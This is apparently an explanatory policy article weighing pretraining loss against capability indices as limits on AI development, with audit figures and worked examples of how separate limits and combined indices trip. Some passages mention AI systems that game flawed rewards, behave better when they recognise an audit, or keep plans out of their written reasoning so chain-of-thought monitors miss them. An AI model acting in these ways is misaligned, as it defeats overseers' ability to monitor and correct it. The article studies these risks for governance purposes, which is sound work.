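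One hypothesis, from a METR research note of 5 December, is that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use the tokens they write before answering. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas the benchmarks behind the ECI and MCI let a model write many tokens before it answers. If OpenAI's progress before 2026 came mainly from better use of tokens, and its later progress came more from lower loss, the indices could have risen steadily throughout.

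This would require gains from better use of tokens to have slowed just as loss began to fall faster. Suppose an index rises 14 points a year throughout, and lower loss contributed one of those points before 2026. If that contribution then grew sevenfold, to 7 points, the contribution of everything else must have fallen from 13 points to 7. That could have happened, but it needs evidence. METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

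If the hypothesis is right, there is no fixed relationship between loss and capability. Regulators couldn't set a loss limit by choosing the ECI score that worried them and looking up the corresponding loss, because that loss would depend on how companies trained their models.

### Making a model look weaker

Developers usually want good scores, but a limit would give them a reason to want bad ones. Kaplan argues that loss is especially easy to worsen without harming the finished model. Developers normally reduce the size of a model's adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, but they could do less of this and make up for it later. They could also add other training objectives, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Some of these choices have innocent reasons, so an auditor might struggle to prove that a company was avoiding the limit.

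Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so a company can worsen that loss with almost no harm to its business. To get a worse score on a general index, the company would have to sell a weaker product or misreport its results, and Kaplan expects auditors to catch misreporting more easily.

That argument is convincing for models on sale but less so for the internal models that matter most for automated research. A company could leave out skills that an internal research model doesn't need, such as law or chess, and have a powerful research tool with a modest index score. Anthropic's Model 2, whose research ability rose far more than its AECI score, shows how this could happen even when a company isn't trying to evade a limit.

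### Riskier training

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would make companies rely more on reinforcement learning. They could train a small, cheap base model and then train it heavily with reinforcement learning, or even move ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage, where the cap wouldn't count it. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks with automatic rewards), and a mistake in a reward can teach a model to behave badly to get a higher score.

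As evidence, Kaplan reports results from automated alignment audits of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Better base models scored better, which fits Kaplan's view that such models learn more general lessons from alignment training. Four models from one company are weak evidence for that, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audits. The audits don't compare a small base model given much more reinforcement learning with a large one given less, which is the choice a cap would create.

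Pachocki's side can reasonably reply that loss matters for monitoring. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Chain-of-thought monitoring can't catch a plan that the model doesn't write out. If such plans are the main danger, loss may track that danger better than a benchmark index does, and it makes sense to wait for a new monitoring method before lowering loss further.

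Kaplan acknowledges that this risk exists and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. But monitoring models can improve along with the models they monitor, and Kaplan thinks a cap on pretraining alone would be more dangerous overall. Neither side has shown which effect is larger.

### Comparing companies

A shared limit has to mean the same thing at every company, and a limit on loss doesn't yet. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but the companies measured these losses on different data, so we can't tell from them which model predicts text better.

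The way a model splits text into tokens can change its loss, even on the same passage. Suppose two models give a whole passage the same probability, with a logarithm of −180. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 240, their losses are 0.90 and 0.75. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same loss.

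The choice of text is a harder problem. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relationship between a model's loss on one dataset and its loss on others depends mainly on the pretraining data and the tokenizer, and much less on the model's size. Two companies could therefore tie on one set of text and be far apart on another. A test on OpenAI's code would probably favour OpenAI, while a public test set would soon end up in everyone's training data. It would be better for independent evaluators to keep a varied collection of private text and test every company's base models on it.

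Companies could start without a common test by setting limits relative to their own earlier models. Mowshowitz thinks the path of loss within one company's models matters most at first. But if every company were allowed to improve only by the same amount on its own previous best, those behind would have to stay behind and would have little reason to sign an agreement.

### Separate limits or one index

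"Loss and other measurements" could mean a separate limit on each measure, with development stopping when any one limit is reached, or a single limit on an index that combines the measures, so that one can offset another.

The four OpenAI models make the difference clear. Suppose the limits are a loss of 0.88 and an AECI score of 145. An index could treat 0.01 of loss as worth four AECI points and stop any model with a positive value of

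(AECI − 145) + 400 × (0.88 − loss).

| Model | Separate limits | Index value | Index limit |
|---|---|---:|---|
| GPT-4o | Allowed | −27.6 | Allowed |
| o1 | Allowed | −12.1 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | Stopped by its loss | −6.4 | Allowed |
| o3 | Stopped by its AECI | −4.8 | Allowed |

Each of the last two models crosses one of the separate limits, but the index limit allows both because each is far enough within the other separate limit to compensate. Lowering the index limit to −7 would rule out both models, but it would also rule out a model with a loss of 0.885 and an AECI of 143, which crosses neither separate limit.

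Separate limits are harder to game than an index. If a company makes its loss look 0.05 worse than it is, it escapes the loss limit, but the AECI limit still applies. Under the index, the same trick lets the company add another 20 AECI points without exceeding the limit. A difference between two companies' tokenizers could have the same effect without any gaming, so if one measure isn't comparable across companies, the index isn't either. An index also allows the shift that worries Kaplan, because a company could use a weaker base model to make room for more reinforcement learning.

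Noise causes fewer false alarms with an index than with a separate limit on each measure. Suppose a model's true position is one standard error inside each of two limits, and the errors are independent. The chance that it appears to cross at least one limit is 29%. If an index averages the two margins, measured in standard errors, the chance of a false alarm falls to 8%, because the errors partly cancel out. With three measures, the chances are 40% for separate limits and 4% for the index.

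But averaging also hides real crossings of a limit. If a model is two standard errors over one limit and two below the other, separate limits catch it 98% of the time and the index only half the time. So separate limits are safer, as long as the list of measures is short and a first alarm leads to a repeat measurement before anyone has to stop development for months.

Even with separate limits on loss and the index, a company could stay within both and still build a dangerous system if loss is easy to manipulate and the index misses specialised research models. Kaplan therefore proposes keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up research, and how far humans remain involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes ways to track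 AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power.

### Limits on the work itself

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a company waiting at a limit can still look for better ways to train its next model. When the limit rises, the company's models might improve very quickly. Limits on finished models don't prevent this, so some proposals also restrict research on training methods.

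Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power that companies use to improve AI capabilities. Compute thresholds in American and European law instead count the operations used to train one model. The definition of capabilities work must let the limit slow progress even if companies relabel what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions but would not exempt safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some work, but in doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

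A limit on total compute covers pretraining and reinforcement learning together, so developers can't get around it by moving effort from one to the other. Its weakness is that better methods get more capability from the same compute. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which seems reasonable for now but could become a mistake if AI systems start finding important improvements with small experiments.

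Kaplan also supports two measures that don't depend on choosing the right number. The first is embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to that of staff, who could test unreleased models and check how a company measured its loss. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. The second is for companies to wait some days after training a new internal model before using it for capabilities research, to allow time for safety tests. Amodei separately announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A delay is easy to define, but without a condition for ending it, nothing ensures that monitoring will have improved by the time training starts.
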